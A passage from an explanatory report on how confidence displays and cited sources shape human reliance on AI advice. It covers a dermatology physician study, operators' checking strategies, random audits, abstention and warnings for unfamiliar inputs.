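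Researchers also have to test whether a model's confidence falls when information is missing. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a test that isolates the effect of wording by adding phrases about ambiguous or incomplete information to medical questions without changing the clinical content or the correct answer. But a model that becomes less confident when a prompt mentions missing information could still be overconfident when a test result is missing and the prompt doesn't mention it.

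### Physicians who saw supporting citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, whereas the participants in the experiments above were not professionals working in their own field. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw a language model's answer with links to medical sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The system displayed no confidence figure, but a source that seems to support an answer can, like a confidence figure, suggest that the answer is safe to accept.

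The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows the cases where either the physician or the model was right and the other was wrong.

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
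| Physician right, model wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Supported answers deserved more weight because they were more often right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when a majority found a supportive source and 66% when they did not. These rates imply that the model gave 24 wrong answers, and that a majority found a supportive source for about 11 of them. Checking for support would therefore have missed nearly half the errors.

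The study does not prove that the sources caused physicians to give up correct answers, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive sources. A physician who found the model's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The result for wrong answers also rests on only 48 decisions. Even so, neither medical training nor having already written down a correct answer reliably protected physicians from a wrong answer that looked well supported.

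### When an error looks safe

Operators who use a confidence display to decide what to check give less scrutiny to outputs marked with high confidence. They are therefore less likely to catch an error marked "96%" than the same error with no figure.

Suppose an operator uses the model in the calibration table, checks all advice marked below 90% and accepts the rest. They would expect about 16 errors among the 400 unchecked cases but would accept 64, nearly a quarter of all the model's errors. After recalibration, those 400 cases would be marked 84%, and the same operator would check everything. Accurate figures can therefore show that no group of cases is reliable enough to accept unchecked, and that the display cannot save the checking work its designers hoped it would.

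The operator may never discover that the model is overconfident, because the checks cover only low-confidence advice. One solution is to check a random sample of high-confidence advice as well. Checking 40 cases would usually expose a model that is right 84% of the time when its stated confidence is 96%. Such a model would make five or more errors in about four out of five samples, while a model that is right 96% of the time would do so in only about one in 50.

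People may still respond too little when they find errors. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, people's reliance on an AI fell less than their trust in it after it made mistakes. It is safer for the organisation to monitor the sample and correct or remove the confidence display than to leave this to each operator.

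### Other ways to limit the harm

Designers can ask operators to decide before they see the AI's advice. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunar and others in which people missed fewer targets when computer-aided detection appeared only after they had searched the image. But the physicians and the participants in the city experiment also answered first, and many still switched to wrong answers. Deciding first gives people an opinion to compare with the advice, but they still have to judge which to believe.

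Another option is to withhold advice when confidence is low. If the model in the calibration table gave no answer when its confidence was below 70%, the accuracy of its remaining advice would rise from 73% to 77%. The operator would have to judge the other 200 cases alone. The model is right in 114 of them, so an operator who is right 65% of the time would get 16 more right than the model, and one who is right 55% of the time would get four fewer. In the income experiment, withholding doubtful predictions would probably have lowered accuracy, because the workers did worse than the model even on those.

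Withholding advice also does not prevent the 64 errors marked above 90% confidence. A language model that decides for itself when to abstain can be overconfident in that decision too. In the abstention test in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 27% of uncertain cases.

Designers could instead show confidence figures only for the kinds of cases on which they have checked calibration. For example, a medical aid might display a percentage only for adults imaged on scanners included in its tests. This would avoid false precision in other cases, but none of the experiments above tested it. The software should also detect those other cases itself, because operators may not recognise them.

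A system can try to detect unfamiliar inputs, and warn operators about them, by measuring how much each input differs from the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases marked 90%, suppose the warning appears for 40 of the 50 images from the new scanner and mistakenly for 48 of the 950 familiar ones. An operator who checked those 88 cases would find about 28 errors, compared with about nine in 88 cases chosen at random. The warning is useful because it does not depend on the confidence figure, which was wrong for the new scanner's images.

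The evidence that people use such warnings well is limited. Participants in the skin-lesion study saw a similar score but only rated the predictions. The heartbeat display gives some indirect support because it helped drivers keep a larger safety margin, but the experimenters had decided in advance that the car would fail in thick fog. A real system would have to detect conditions that its designers may not have anticipated, without giving so many false warnings that operators began to ignore them.
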